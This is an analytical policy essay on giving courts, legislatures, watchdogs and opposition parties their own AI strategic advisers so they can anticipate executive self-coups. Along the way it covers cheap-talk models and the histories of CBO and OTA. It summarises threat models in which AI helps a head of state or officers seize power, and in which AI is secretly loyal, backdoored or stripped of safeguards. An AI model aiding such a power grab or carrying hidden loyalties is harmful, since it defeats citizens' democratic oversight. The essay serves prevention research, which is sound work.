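# Giving courts, legislatures, opposition parties and watchdogs their own AI strategic analysis

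## What is proposed and where the idea came from

AI systems may become good enough at political and strategic analysis to help a country notice an attempt to seize power and prepare against it. Since 2023, an economist, several lawyers and a few AI researchers have asked who in a country should have these systems. Between them, they have suggested legislatures, courts, oversight bodies and rival political parties, as well as the head of government.

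A hypothetical case shows why it matters who controls AI strategic analysis. A president expects to lose the next election and plans to stay in office anyway. Aides draft an emergency decree, the defence ministry moves a loyal brigade closer to the capital, and the budget office shifts money to the presidential guard. Each step looks ordinary to the clerk who handles it. Only one AI system in the country has access to enough of the paperwork to connect the steps, and the president's security staff run it. If they follow procedure, they report what they find to the president, but if they are part of the plan, they keep quiet and can use the system to improve the plan.

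### Four abilities under one name

Anticipatory capability is the ability to forecast a power grab, recognise its early signs, work out how it would proceed and prepare a response. A power grab is an attempt to take or keep state power in breach of the constitution, by force or by legal manoeuvre. In the president's case, forecasting would mean estimating, before anyone has acted, the chance that the president will refuse to hand over office in January, say 5%. Recognising the signs would mean seeing that the decree, the brigade and the money are parts of one plan. To work out how the plan would proceed, an analyst would take the president's side and ask which judge might agree to postpone the vote, which commanders would obey and in which week the legislature is away. To prepare a response, the speaker of the legislature would write a notice recalling its members and an opposition party's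 lawyers would draft a court petition, both before the decree appears.

An AI adviser is an AI system used for strategic or political analysis, whether it answers single questions or works through long tasks as an agent. The same adviser could help people stage a coup or prevent one, because planning against a coup involves working out how to carry one out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar conceded that defensive uses of AI can look very similar to offensive ones. They gave the example of computer security, where a defender has to find a flaw before patching it.

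Much of what parliaments and ministries call AI adoption is different from strategic analysis. A chatbot that summarises bills or helps answer voters' letters saves a legislator's staff time, but it doesn't show them what the president is planning. Auditing the government's own AI is also a separate task, because an auditor checking whether a ministry's system obeys the law may not need to forecast anything. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask whether AI could help members of Congress serve constituents better, and whether the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is equipped to oversee the executive's AI.

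Foresight about AI is easy to confuse with foresight produced using AI. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) calls for "hubs of strategic AI foresight", its term for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Bureau of Emerging Threats. Both are in the executive branch, and part of their job would be to carry out the administration's AI priorities.

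### Executive, watchdog, self-coup

"The executive" is the head of state or government, together with the ministries, agencies and forces that answer to that office. In the United States, this means the president and federal agencies, which are separate from Congress. The executive and legislature are less separate in a parliamentary system, where the prime minister usually leads the legislative majority and the executive's civil servants play a larger part in developing policy, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

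A watchdog is a public body that audits or investigates the executive. Examples include national audit offices, ombudsmen, who take up citizens' complaints, and American inspectors general, who investigate a department from inside it. The term "independent institutions" covers watchdogs, legislatures and courts, because they hold public powers that the executive does not direct. Some are more independent than others, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether oversight bodies can learn enough about what the executive is doing while staying independent of the president.

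The term does not cover opposition parties, because they have seats and supporters but no public powers of their own. In a parliamentary system, however, they may be the only organised group in the legislature with a motive to scrutinise the prime minister.

A self-coup is a power grab by someone who already holds the highest executive office. Forethought illustrates this with a scenario it calls an "executive coup". A head of state puts the development of all frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time, under a new government agency and takes sole access for himself to an AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides. He has opponents prosecuted selectively, stages a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature and installs a governing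 body of his own. In a companion scenario, the plotters are military officers, who hack the AI system the armed forces rely on for advice and use it to tell everyone in uniform that the coup has already succeeded. An alert presidential staff with a good, separate AI adviser might catch the officers, but it offers little protection against the head of state it works for.

### From a list of questions to a recommendation

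The fear that a legislature will fall behind the executive in technology is older than the current generation of AI. In 2019 Marci Harris, cofounder of the POPVOX Foundation, described an "interbranch" pacing problem in technology generally. The Brennan Center summarises it as Congress losing its capacity to act as an equal as it lags behind the executive.

The economist Tyler Cowen appears to have been the first to frame the problem in terms of a powerful AI adviser. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, he published *AGI and the division of powers within government* on Marginal Revolution. He imagined a system some way beyond the models of the day that could outperform people at judging regulations, managing geopolitics and writing Supreme Court opinions, and could devise the most effective campaign strategies. He saw few questions about political access if everyone could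 use it. But if the service were expensive, or restricted by law or for national security, somebody would have to decide who in government could consult it.

Cowen asked whether any member of the House of Representatives could put questions to an AI strategic analysis system, and whether that would give incumbents a new advantage over challengers. He also asked whether the president could treat the system as a kind of weapon, use it at will and veto other people's access, and whether the rival candidate for president would have any access. In Britain, he asked whether the opposition would get equal access, and who would count as the opposition. He thought that giving access to every representative would create the same security problems as seating them all on an intelligence committee.

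The post consists almost entirely of questions. Cowen worried about who gains an advantage in ordinary politics, and he did not discuss coups or propose a rule. A mild version of the restricted case he imagined has since come about. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list from 2026, mentions a recent executive order that gives at least some parts of the US government frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Such use of a frontier model by selected bodies before its wider release is called early access.

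Cowen assumed that the adviser would be good and that its users would believe it. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, suggested how rival parties could come to believe the same adviser. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model for predictive accuracy, or use an existing one. Each camp would then use interpretability techniques, which examine what a neural network represents internally, to find out what the model treats as true. Shulman expected the separate systems to agree, much as scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs. A party would then have its own grounds for accepting a forecast that suited its opponents. He also said that costs could fall far enough for a watchdog organisation to check a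 billion claims.

Shulman was thinking of policy and journalism, not power grabs. The scheme depends on each party being able to verify, itself or through people it trusts, that the AI is honest, a step he called potentially critical. He did not discuss how a party out of office would pay for its model or staff the team to inspect it.

In a Forethought paper from April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended that AI developers share general-purpose intellectual labour and strategy capabilities widely, ideally with the public. They were concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including strategic planning. If public release poses other risks, they would have developers share these capabilities with many people inside the AI project, with the project's auditors and oversight bodies, and with the executive and legislative branches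 of government.

A later passage on strategy capabilities adds board members, foreign governments and "representatives from all political parties". A third version, in the appendix, includes regulators, journalists, civil society groups and academics, and specifies people from multiple parties within the listed government bodies. A small party without a seat in the legislature would get access under "all political parties" but might get none under "multiple parties".

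Two sentences in that appendix come closest to anticipatory capability. In the first, Davidson and colleagues recommend giving trusted outsiders the same level of access as the head of state and the executives of the AI project. The second gives priority to defensive use, such as asking how to reduce the risk of coups, with several independent parties monitoring that use. The rest of the recommendation aims more broadly to stop any one person from gaining a large strategic lead over everyone else. Where a developer does withhold a capability, Davidson and colleagues want logs of its use to go to several trusted parties. They also point out that even when two offices have the same model, the one with far more computing power to run it will get better work out of it.

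Courts are on none of these lists. One list of recipients for potentially dangerous capabilities includes representatives of "both branches of government", which leaves out the judiciary. Elsewhere in the mitigations, judges could have a veto over orders to military AI and help oversee any centralised national AI project, but those roles involve reviewing what others do and don't give judges an AI adviser of their own. It is also unclear whether a watchdog such as a national audit office would qualify, because the auditors Forethought has in mind mostly audit AI companies. For political parties, the text refers only to "representatives", without specifying how they would be chosen or whether the government may see what they ask.

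Davidson returned to the idea that July in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*. He argued that even if AI development ends up in one organisation, the law can require that organisation to share its systems with "the checks and balances". His example, though, was cybersecurity teams in the government and the military, which belong to the executive. Asked what one could track to see a coup coming, he included how much companies share strategy capabilities with US political parties and parts of government. He offered this as something to measure and did not describe how the sharing would be arranged.

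### The lawyers' version

American legal scholars approached the subject through the separation of powers. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture on how AI concentrates authority in the presidency, proposed an independent inspector general for AI. It also proposed restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress closed in 1995, and giving courts technical education and access to AI experts. These measures would supply people who understand AI, but they would not give a judge or a committee chair an AI system to advise them. Rozenshtein also warned that legislators and judges who understand the technology may still defer to the president.

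The agenda he wrote with Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter in May 2026 goes further. It starts from the hypothesis that, without specific countermeasures, AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts. If so, keeping the constitutional balance may require "differential acceleration", a deliberate effort to speed up AI capabilities in those branches, especially the judiciary. O'Keefe and colleagues ask which tools could narrow the gap without compromising other judicial values, but they don't name any. They also ask whether the traditional reason for deferring to the executive would still hold if AI gave judges and legislators comparable expertise, which suggests that they have legal and technical expertise in mind more than warnings of a coup. The agenda does not include opposition parties among the bodies to strengthen.

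The agenda also raises the possibility of building the executive's AI so that it reports abuses to Congress automatically. Forethought's researchers suggested something similar in 2025, under the name "AI whistleblowing", and in 2026 proposed automatically flagging suspicious AI behaviour to congressional committees or to the special courts that oversee intelligence surveillance. Such an alarm might give a legislature one part of anticipatory capability, the ability to recognise signs, at little cost. But the alarm would be part of a system the executive runs, so a president who can change or replace that system may be able to remove it. A plot worked out on paper would also never set it off.

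Forethought's 2026 list is the most practical of these proposals and the least specific about strategy. Forethought wants the legislative and judicial branches to use AI more, because it expects meaningful oversight to depend increasingly on it. It suggests training, custom tools, fellowships that bring technical experts into Congress, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment. It does not specify whether "custom tools" means an adviser that looks for signs of a self-coup or a better way to search case law. It mentions the opposition only to note that the party that does not hold the presidency may soon control Congress, which would give Congress more reason to investigate.

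None of these works contains a worked-out design for a court or an opposition party. A design for a court would have to specify whether a judge may consult the adviser only about a case before the court, and whether the parties see the answer. A design for an opposition party would have to specify who holds the account, what government data the adviser may read, and who can cut off the service.

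## The argument for spreading the capability beyond the executive

The case for giving other institutions AI advisers of their own rests on five premises:

1. People who hold executive power are among those most likely to attempt a power grab.
2. If the country's only adviser is loyal to them, nobody else will get a faithful warning from it.
3. Legislatures, courts, watchdogs and opposition parties with their own analysis would learn of an attempt in time.
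4. Once they knew, they could do something about it.
5. The country would gain more from this than it would risk by putting the same capability in more hands.

### Heads of state as likely plotters

Forethought names heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, along with military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. It argues that even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, and that AI could replace these people with systems that obey one person. A head of state is well placed to demand such obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power, and the president insists that they follow his orders as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority.

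O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American officials have reasons to resist illegal orders that an AI agent would lack if its developers had optimised it for obedience. An official who refuses an illegal order has legal protection against dismissal, and one who obeys may face prosecution under the next president. Some officials also have moral objections, or leak to the press.

This is a forecast about AI that surpasses top human experts, so counting past coups can't settle it. But the premise requires only that the risk from presidents is not negligible, so even someone who thinks generals are more dangerous can accept it. If generals are the main danger, the president should keep his AI adviser while other institutions gain their own. The case is harder when the threat is the head of an AI company. Forethought warns that such a person could build AI that is secretly loyal to them, and a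 legislature might then be buying its adviser from the plotter.

### Advice from someone with a stake in the answer

Economists' standard model of advice from an expert with a stake in the decision comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something, and a receiver must act on what the sender says. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver can't check it. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021) corrected errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

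Suppose the president's security chief runs the country's only AI adviser and reports to the legislature. The danger of a power grab, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the chief knows θ, but the legislature has to choose a level of response, y. It wants the response to match the danger, so its loss is (y − θ)². The chief wants a response lower by b, so his loss is (y − (θ − b))². Both sides know b, the size of his bias.

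Suppose b = 0.05, a small bias. If the legislature accepted every figure at face value, the chief would report a danger of 0.60 as 0.55 and get the response he wanted. Knowing this, the legislature would add 0.05 to his figures, so he would report 0.50, and so on. The legislature therefore can't trust exact figures, but it can trust coarse reports, because switching from one to another would change its response by more than the chief wants.

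The cut-offs between reports follow from a formula in Crawford and Sobel's paper, which Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, restate. For an adviser who overstates by b and has N possible messages, cut-off number n is

aₙ = n/N − 2n(N − n)b.

The first cut-off has to be above zero, so 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, where N is the number of messages. With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4, so the maximum is three messages. The cut-offs are then 0.133 and 0.467. For an adviser who understates, they are the mirror image, 0.533 and 0.867.

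| The chief's report | Actual danger | The legislature's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Medium | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| High | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

At a danger of exactly 0.533, the chief wants a response of 0.483, which is halfway between 0.267 and 0.700, so he is indifferent between saying "low" and "medium". He prefers the truthful report on either side of that point.

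A larger bias makes the chief's reports less informative. With b = 0.1, they can distinguish only two levels of danger, and he raises the alarm only when the danger is above 0.7. With b = 0.2, he raises it only above 0.9. At b = 0.25 or more, his reports carry no information, and the legislature does as well by ignoring him.

The table also shows why people believe an admission against interest. "High" narrows the danger to a range 0.133 wide, while "low" leaves a range four times as wide. If the danger were 0.8, the chief would want a response of 0.75. Saying "medium" gets him 0.70 and saying "high" gets him 0.933, so he has no reason to say "high" unless the danger really is above 0.867. But advice that leans the way the adviser is biased can be the more precise when the adviser has to spend resources to gather the information, according to *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*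 (Pei, 2015).

The model only partly supports the claim that a loyal adviser won't warn anyone else. With b = 0.05, the legislature's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing, so reports from a mildly biased security chief remove about four-fifths of the loss. But a president planning a self-coup wants no response, however great the danger is. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT teaching slides, uses a sender who always wants the same action as a textbook case in which no message is informative. The legislature also can't tell which kind of president it has, because it may have heard "low" from an honest chief for years and will hear "low" again in the year of the plot.

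### What a second adviser changes

Krishna and Morgan added a second expert to the model. Both experts know the truth and each other's biases, and they speak in turn, in public. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision maker gains nothing from consulting the more biased one. In one of their examples, with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, the decision maker's average loss is 0.008 when she consults only the less biased expert and about 0.025 at best when she relies on both, because the second expert's presence makes the first less precise. So a second AI adviser may add nothing if it is controlled by another minister who also wants to protect the president, or by the president's party in the legislature.

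Hearing from advisers with opposite biases helps the legislature learn the true danger. Suppose an opposition party's analyst, who wants a stronger response than the danger warrants, speaks first. The legislature adopts her figure unless the security chief replies with one that is lower by at least 2b, in which case it adopts his. With b still at 0.05 and a true danger of 0.60, the chief would like a response of 0.55. If the analyst says 0.60, the best he can do by disagreeing is 0.50, which is just as far from what he wants, so he lets her figure stand. If she exaggerates and says 0.63, he replies with 0.53, and the legislature adopts a weaker response than if she had told the truth.

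In this equilibrium, the legislature learns the exact danger whenever the danger is above 2b, which is 0.10 here. Even a chief with a bias of 0.4, whose advice is worthless on its own, becomes useful, because the legislature learns any danger above 0.8 exactly. In *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version of Krishna and Morgan's paper, a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

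The method fails when both experts are what Krishna and Morgan call extremists, because two extremists convey nothing, together or separately. With these loss functions, an extremist has a bias of 0.5 or more, enough to prefer the most extreme response whatever the truth is. A president who is planning a self-coup and an opposition that calls every decree a coup would come close to being two such extremists. An opposition party's adviser therefore helps the legislature most if the party sometimes admits that a decree is harmless.

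Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that when a question has more than one dimension, two biased experts can together reveal everything, provided their biases don't lie along the same line. In the model, the decision maker relies on each expert only along a direction that the expert's bias doesn't affect. Battaglini (1999), a draft with the same title, gives the example of the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmental groups supplied information about health, the car industry supplied information about jobs, and members learned a good deal from the two together. The draft also considers experts who report at the same time and have a tiny chance of being mistaken. Full revelation survives those mistakes when there are two dimensions, but not when there is only one.

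### Where the model may not fit

Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts are perfectly informed. An opposition party's analyst usually hasn't seen the brigade's orders or the budget transfers, so she can't name the right figure, and the chief can dismiss her honest mistakes as exaggeration. An opposition party would therefore need government data as well as a good AI model to serve as the second expert.

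The legislature in the model also can't check anything the adviser says. In practice, its staff could compare a budget report with bank records, or ask a commander why the brigade moved. If the legislature's own AI adviser helped with that checking, the benefit would be larger than in the model. The model also assumes that danger is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is unlikely because power grabs are rare. The cut-offs therefore illustrate how bias hides information and aren't estimates for any real country.

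An AI system has no career to protect, so the bias in this example comes from the security chief, who decides which of the system's findings to pass on. If developers trained the system to give the same honest answer to anyone who asked, and the legislature could question it directly, one system might serve the whole country. The premise is strongest where the executive controls both the system's training and who may use it.

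### Time to act, and the risk of more hands

Even if the president's adviser would stay silent, another institution still has to notice the plot in time and have some power to stop it. Later sections examine evidence on whether one would, including what legislatures did with their own human analysts, how often AI warnings are wrong, and which powers a court or watchdog can use at short notice.

The risk of spreading the capability can be weighed against the benefit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a president will attempt a self-coup during a term, and that outside analysis raises the chance of the attempt failing by ten percentage points. The analysis would then prevent a successful self-coup in 0.5% of terms. If spreading the capability added less than a 0.5% chance per term of a successful power grab by one of the new users, the country would be better off, leaving aside false alarms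 and assuming that all power grabs are equally bad. These figures are invented, but they show that a small added risk could cancel the benefit.

The added risk may be smaller than it first appears. A head auditor who learns how to stage a coup still commands no troops, whereas the president already does. An opposition party might win the next election and misuse what it has learned, but by then it would have the executive's AI adviser anyway. This argument applies to strategic analysis but not to every AI capability. Forethought describes coups in which plotters use AI to hack military robots or design new weapons, where the AI supplies the force as well as the plan. A legislature can have a forecasting and analysis tool without also getting the ability to break into military systems.

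### The president gets more from the same tool

Giving everyone the same AI adviser could still widen the gap between the branches of government. In the lecture that introduced the phrase "unitary artificial executive", Rozenshtein described five ways AI strengthens an American president. For example, AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure could make emergencies, and the powers that come with them, nearly permanent. Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every law against every violator. The government could also flood public debate with messages tailored to each citizen, and use military AI that is secret, hard to understand and too fast for outsiders to review.

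The fifth concerns control over the government itself. Under unitary executive theory, all executive authority belongs to the president, but no president can supervise nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein imagines an AI model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would check their decisions against it, and White House staff would show the president a sample of its judgements so that he could correct them. Officials could then follow the president's inferred views on matters he had never considered, such as wetlands permits and organic labelling.

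O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the executive has the "energy" and "unity" to make the most of AI, while Congress is a "they" and not an "it". Congress has no single set of preferences on which anyone could train a model. The executive also runs more programmes, so it has more work to give AI.

Jack Goldsmith questioned much of this in a conversation with Rozenshtein, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that the US government could build such a system within three to five years, or that a model could reliably predict what a president would want. He also asked why it would amount to dictatorship if voters had chosen the president and the law constrained the AI. Rozenshtein accepted that practical obstacles could slow development. But he answered that the AI only has to follow the president's wishes better than human officials do, and that even a modest increase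 in power matters when the president is already so strong compared with Congress. He also said nobody is sure how to build legal constraints into the AI.

If Rozenshtein is right, legislatures shouldn't expect equal AI tools to make them equal to the president. But noticing a plot takes less unity than running a government. A single committee lawyer or auditor who connects the decree, the brigade and the money can warn others before the legislature agrees on anything. Withholding advisers from everyone else also wouldn't take away the president's. Rozenshtein's objection is stronger after the warning, because a divided legislature then has to agree on a response while the president can act alone.

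### Legislatures that would rather not know

Congress may already know enough to act but choose not to. Rozenshtein warns that legislators may defer to the president even when they understand AI. He adds that both parties want presidential power when they hold the presidency, and that a president can veto limits on his own authority. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a Congress driven more by partisanship than by a wish to defend its powers, which has often gone along with presidents who acted without clear authority.

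Giving the adviser only to the legislature's leaders is a serious problem if the president's party controls the chamber, because those leaders may ignore a warning or pass it to the president. Giving advisers to opposition parties, courts and watchdogs as well reduces this problem, since an opposition party is rarely unwilling to accuse a president. Knowledge can also make legislators more willing to act, because it is harder to stay quiet about a dated public forecast that has begun to come true than about a suspicion. There is also some evidence from before AI that legislatures with more analytical capacity restrain presidents more. None of this helps if most legislators support the president's power grab.

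### Keeping foresight in the executive

The America First Policy Institute wants its two proposed foresight hubs in the executive branch to help keep the United States ahead of its adversaries. It points out that officials failed to foresee AI's demand for electricity, which it thinks a small office could have predicted by following trends in computing. One hub, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, would receive $50–100 million a year and report every quarter on international AI competition. The other, the Bureau of Emerging Threats in the State Department, would study how adversaries turn technology into weapons.

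Speed and secrecy are the usual reasons for leaving this work to the executive. Rozenshtein illustrates how fast events could move with a scenario in which a foreign military AI probes the American electricity grid. US Cyber Command's AI detects the probe and disrupts the attacker's military networks within three minutes, before any human officer knows and too quickly for any legislature to take part in the decision.

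A self-coup is usually slower. The president in the earlier example needs weeks to draft the decree and move the brigade, and a committee can study those steps without delaying a response to a foreign cyberattack. The institute's proposal doesn't argue against giving legislatures their own analysis, and it would send the quarterly report to the leaders of the intelligence and China committees in both chambers. But the report would come from an office that answers to the president. The institute worries that a future administration could use these offices for its own purposes, and it asks Congress to protect their missions in law. It is concerned about diversity programmes, but a president could also tell the same offices not to examine what his own staff are doing.

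### Training the executive's AI to obey the law

It might be better to stop the president's AI from helping with a power grab than to help others detect one. Developers already train AI models to refuse some requests. Under the approach O'Keefe and co-authors call law-following AI, developers would also train them to refuse illegal actions. An AI agent would then refuse to move money to the presidential guard without authority. Forethought similarly recommends that AI companies' specifications and government contracts forbid AI from helping with coups.

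This remedy has an advantage over a warning because the refusal comes before the harm and doesn't depend on a divided legislature. It could also replace some of the resistance lost when AI takes over the work of officials who might have said no.

Rozenshtein thinks the idea makes sense but sees several obstacles. Developers would have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. It is unclear how far the Constitution allows Congress to regulate the president's AI, and Congress may not want to. A self-coup by legal manoeuvre is an especially hard case, because each step may come with a legal opinion saying it is lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the danger of biased opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive on what the law permits. An AI trained to defer to those opinions would help with the self-coup, but if developers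 trained it to overrule them, an AI company would in effect be deciding constitutional disputes.

Somebody outside the executive would also have to check that the AI still follows the law after each update. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how Congress could be confident that a system has no backdoor that makes it break the law under certain conditions. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it expects that one person could not remove some of them, such as technically enforced terms of service. Automatic reports to oversight bodies could reveal some tampering, but a legislature would still need its own experts, and probably its own AI, to tell whether the reports were complete. Law-following AI would make a self-coup harder while it remained in place, and outside analysis would matter most if the president replaced it with a more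 obedient system.

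## What happened when other branches had their own analysts

The closest evidence on how other institutions would use AI advisers is how they have used human ones. The US Congress has had its own budget office since 1975 and had a technology office until 1995. Political scientists have measured whether presidents behave differently when Congress has more staff. In South Korea and Germany, people outside the executive tried to foresee an abuse of power.

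The American offices' record can show whether politicians trust an adviser that contradicts them, and whether they keep paying for it, but not whether an AI adviser would connect the decree, the brigade and the money. Congressional analysts check a budget that the president has published and wants Congress to pass, while someone planning a self-coup hides the plan. Budget analysts also make hundreds of estimates a year, which members can compare with what later happens, but a country may go decades without a power grab that would test an adviser's warnings.

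### Ending the president's monopoly on budget figures

Until the 1970s, Congress voted on spending in many separate bills, and nobody in Congress was responsible for adding them up. The president had a budget bureau, now called the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), so only he offered a plan for the whole budget. According to the Congressional Budget Office, Congress also could not produce budget or economic information independently of the executive.

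President Richard Nixon turned this weakness into a constitutional dispute. He signed spending bills and then refused to spend the money on programmes he opposed, a practice called impoundment. *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* (Joyce, 2024) describes how Congress responded with a law that Nixon signed in July 1974, a month before he resigned over Watergate. The law created two budget committees and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). It also required a president who wants to cancel spending to ask Congress, and to spend the money if Congress doesn't approve within 45 days.

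The House of Representatives wanted the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to be modest. Robert Reischauer, who later directed CBO, compared the House's idea to a manhole: Congress would drop a bill in, hear grinding noises and get a cost estimate back twenty minutes later. The Senate wanted broader policy analysis, and its candidate, the economist Alice Rivlin, became the first director. Under her, CBO decided not to make policy recommendations.

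Many members doubted that Rivlin, who had worked in Democratic administrations, would be neutral. Congressional Republicans grew more suspicious when CBO questioned the budget assumptions of Gerald Ford, a Republican. They began to change their minds when CBO criticised the energy plan of Jimmy Carter, a Democrat. CBO then challenged Ronald Reagan's economic forecasts. CBO seems to have earned its reputation by reporting against its presumed bias, much as an adviser would in Crawford and Sobel's model.

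Joyce sees nothing improper in OMB supporting the president's policies. But before CBO existed, reporters and members of Congress who doubted OMB's figures had no alternative source. CBO gave them one, which was especially useful to the party that did not hold the White House. Former OMB career staff also reported using the prospect of a rival estimate to persuade political appointees to tone down their claims. If AI advisers had the same effect, a president's security staff might be more candid with a legislature that could get analysis elsewhere.

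CBO's estimates sometimes influenced what became law. Bill Clinton's administration said its health plan would reduce the deficit over ten years, but CBO estimated that the plan would increase it, and Joyce thinks this contributed to the plan's defeat. Barack Obama later promised not to sign a health bill that added to the deficit, which gave CBO great influence over the final form of the Affordable Care Act. But having its own figures didn't make it easier for Congress to reach agreement with a president. In 1995 a dispute over whether to use OMB's or CBO's economic assumptions helped cause what was then the longest government shutdown.

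Most of CBO's influence comes from routine work. The 1974 law requires a cost estimate for almost every bill that a committee sends to the full chamber, and from 2015 to 2023 CBO produced an average of 668 a year. Committees often ask for an informal estimate while they are still drafting, and rewrite the bill if it would cost more than they intended. CBO therefore doesn't have to win members' attention each time it has something to tell them.

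A separate office can still make the same mistake as the executive. When George W. Bush proposed his tax cut in 2001, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the White House both projected ten-year surpluses of about $5.6 trillion, because neither had recognised that the dot-com boom was temporary. CBO has had less influence on the overall budget in the past fifteen years, when Congress has paid little attention to deficits.

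Joyce finds it somewhat surprising that CBO has survived, given how often its estimates get in members' way. He draws on a 2021 analysis by Rocco, who gives much of the credit to the budget committees. They saw a strong CBO as a source of their own power and defended it. Other members who disliked CBO's answers found it more useful to ask it different questions than to abolish it.

### The office Congress closed

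The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came closer than CBO to being able to anticipate developments, at least on paper. Congress created it in 1972 to provide "early indications" of the good and bad effects of technology. Like CBO's supporters, OTA's complained that the executive had more expertise than Congress. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. OTA produced about 750 reports and other publications over two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's history of the office, *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

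OTA had powers that an AI adviser to a legislature would also need. Executive agencies had to give it information on request. Its board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, could issue subpoenas. But only the board, the director or a committee chair could start a study. The senior minority member of a committee had to ask the chair to make the request, so the minority's access depended partly on the majority party.

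Critics had several complaints about OTA. Its studies could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes already decided by then. Some members thought other agencies did the same work, and others thought OTA was biased. The quarrel over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles, did the most to spread that last view among conservatives. After an OTA study cast doubt on the technology, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme, and experts from the programme's own office disputed the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three outside analysts to review the study. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage objected that they were also unsympathetic to missile defence.

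When an analysis office loses standing after criticising a president's favourite project, members of Congress who can't judge the science will struggle to tell whether the office was biased or right. The Congressional Budget Office faced similar suspicion, but it could soon cite a dispute with a president of the other party as evidence of its impartiality, and its forecasts were easier to check.

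In 1995, a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The party had pledged to cut legislative branch staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment*, and OTA was a small office, with a $22 million budget and around 200 staff. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, conceded that OTA had done a good job but argued that other agencies could take over its work. A plan to keep a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service failed. The legislative process required Congressional Budget Office estimates but not OTA reports, so Congress could close OTA without changing how it passed bills.

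Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so reviving it requires only funding. In December 2015, Representative Bill Foster and 14 colleagues, two of them Republicans, asked the Speaker for that funding (Ambrose 2016, *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment*). The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* attributes this largely to a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which recommended strengthening existing agencies instead. Only a few members seemed committed to a full revival at a House hearing in December 2019, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Sean Casten (2019). In 2025, 34 representatives asked for $6 million again, without success.

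Part of OTA's work moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body that also serves Congress. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then set up a dedicated unit, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140.

The latest attempt to revive OTA is a bipartisan House bill from 29 October 2026, which would bring it back as the Congressional Office of Technology. The bill's terms, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, answer some of the old complaints. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval and would get a reply within 14 days. The office would publish how many requests it had received and completed from each party. But the bill specifies no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, and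 similar bills in earlier Congresses did not advance. The title of the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) identifies a further problem, which is that members have to want the answers. A legislature that bought an AI adviser would have the same problem, however fast the adviser was.

### Do better-staffed legislatures restrain presidents?

CBO and OTA are only two offices. To find a broader pattern, Bolton and Thrower (2016), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, counted the non-ceremonial executive orders that American presidents issued each year from 1905 to 2013. These orders tell officials how to carry out the law. A president might be expected to issue more of them when his opponents control Congress, because he can't get the laws he wants.

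Bolton and Thrower argued that this would happen only when Congress was weak. With enough expert staff, Congress can write detailed laws that leave an opposing president less discretion, and can then check what the agencies do. They dated the change to the mid-1940s. In 1914, the committees of both chambers had a total of just over 300 staff, and before 1946 Congress often borrowed experts from the executive. A 1946 reform gave each committee its own professional staff, and total committee staff nearly doubled by 1950.

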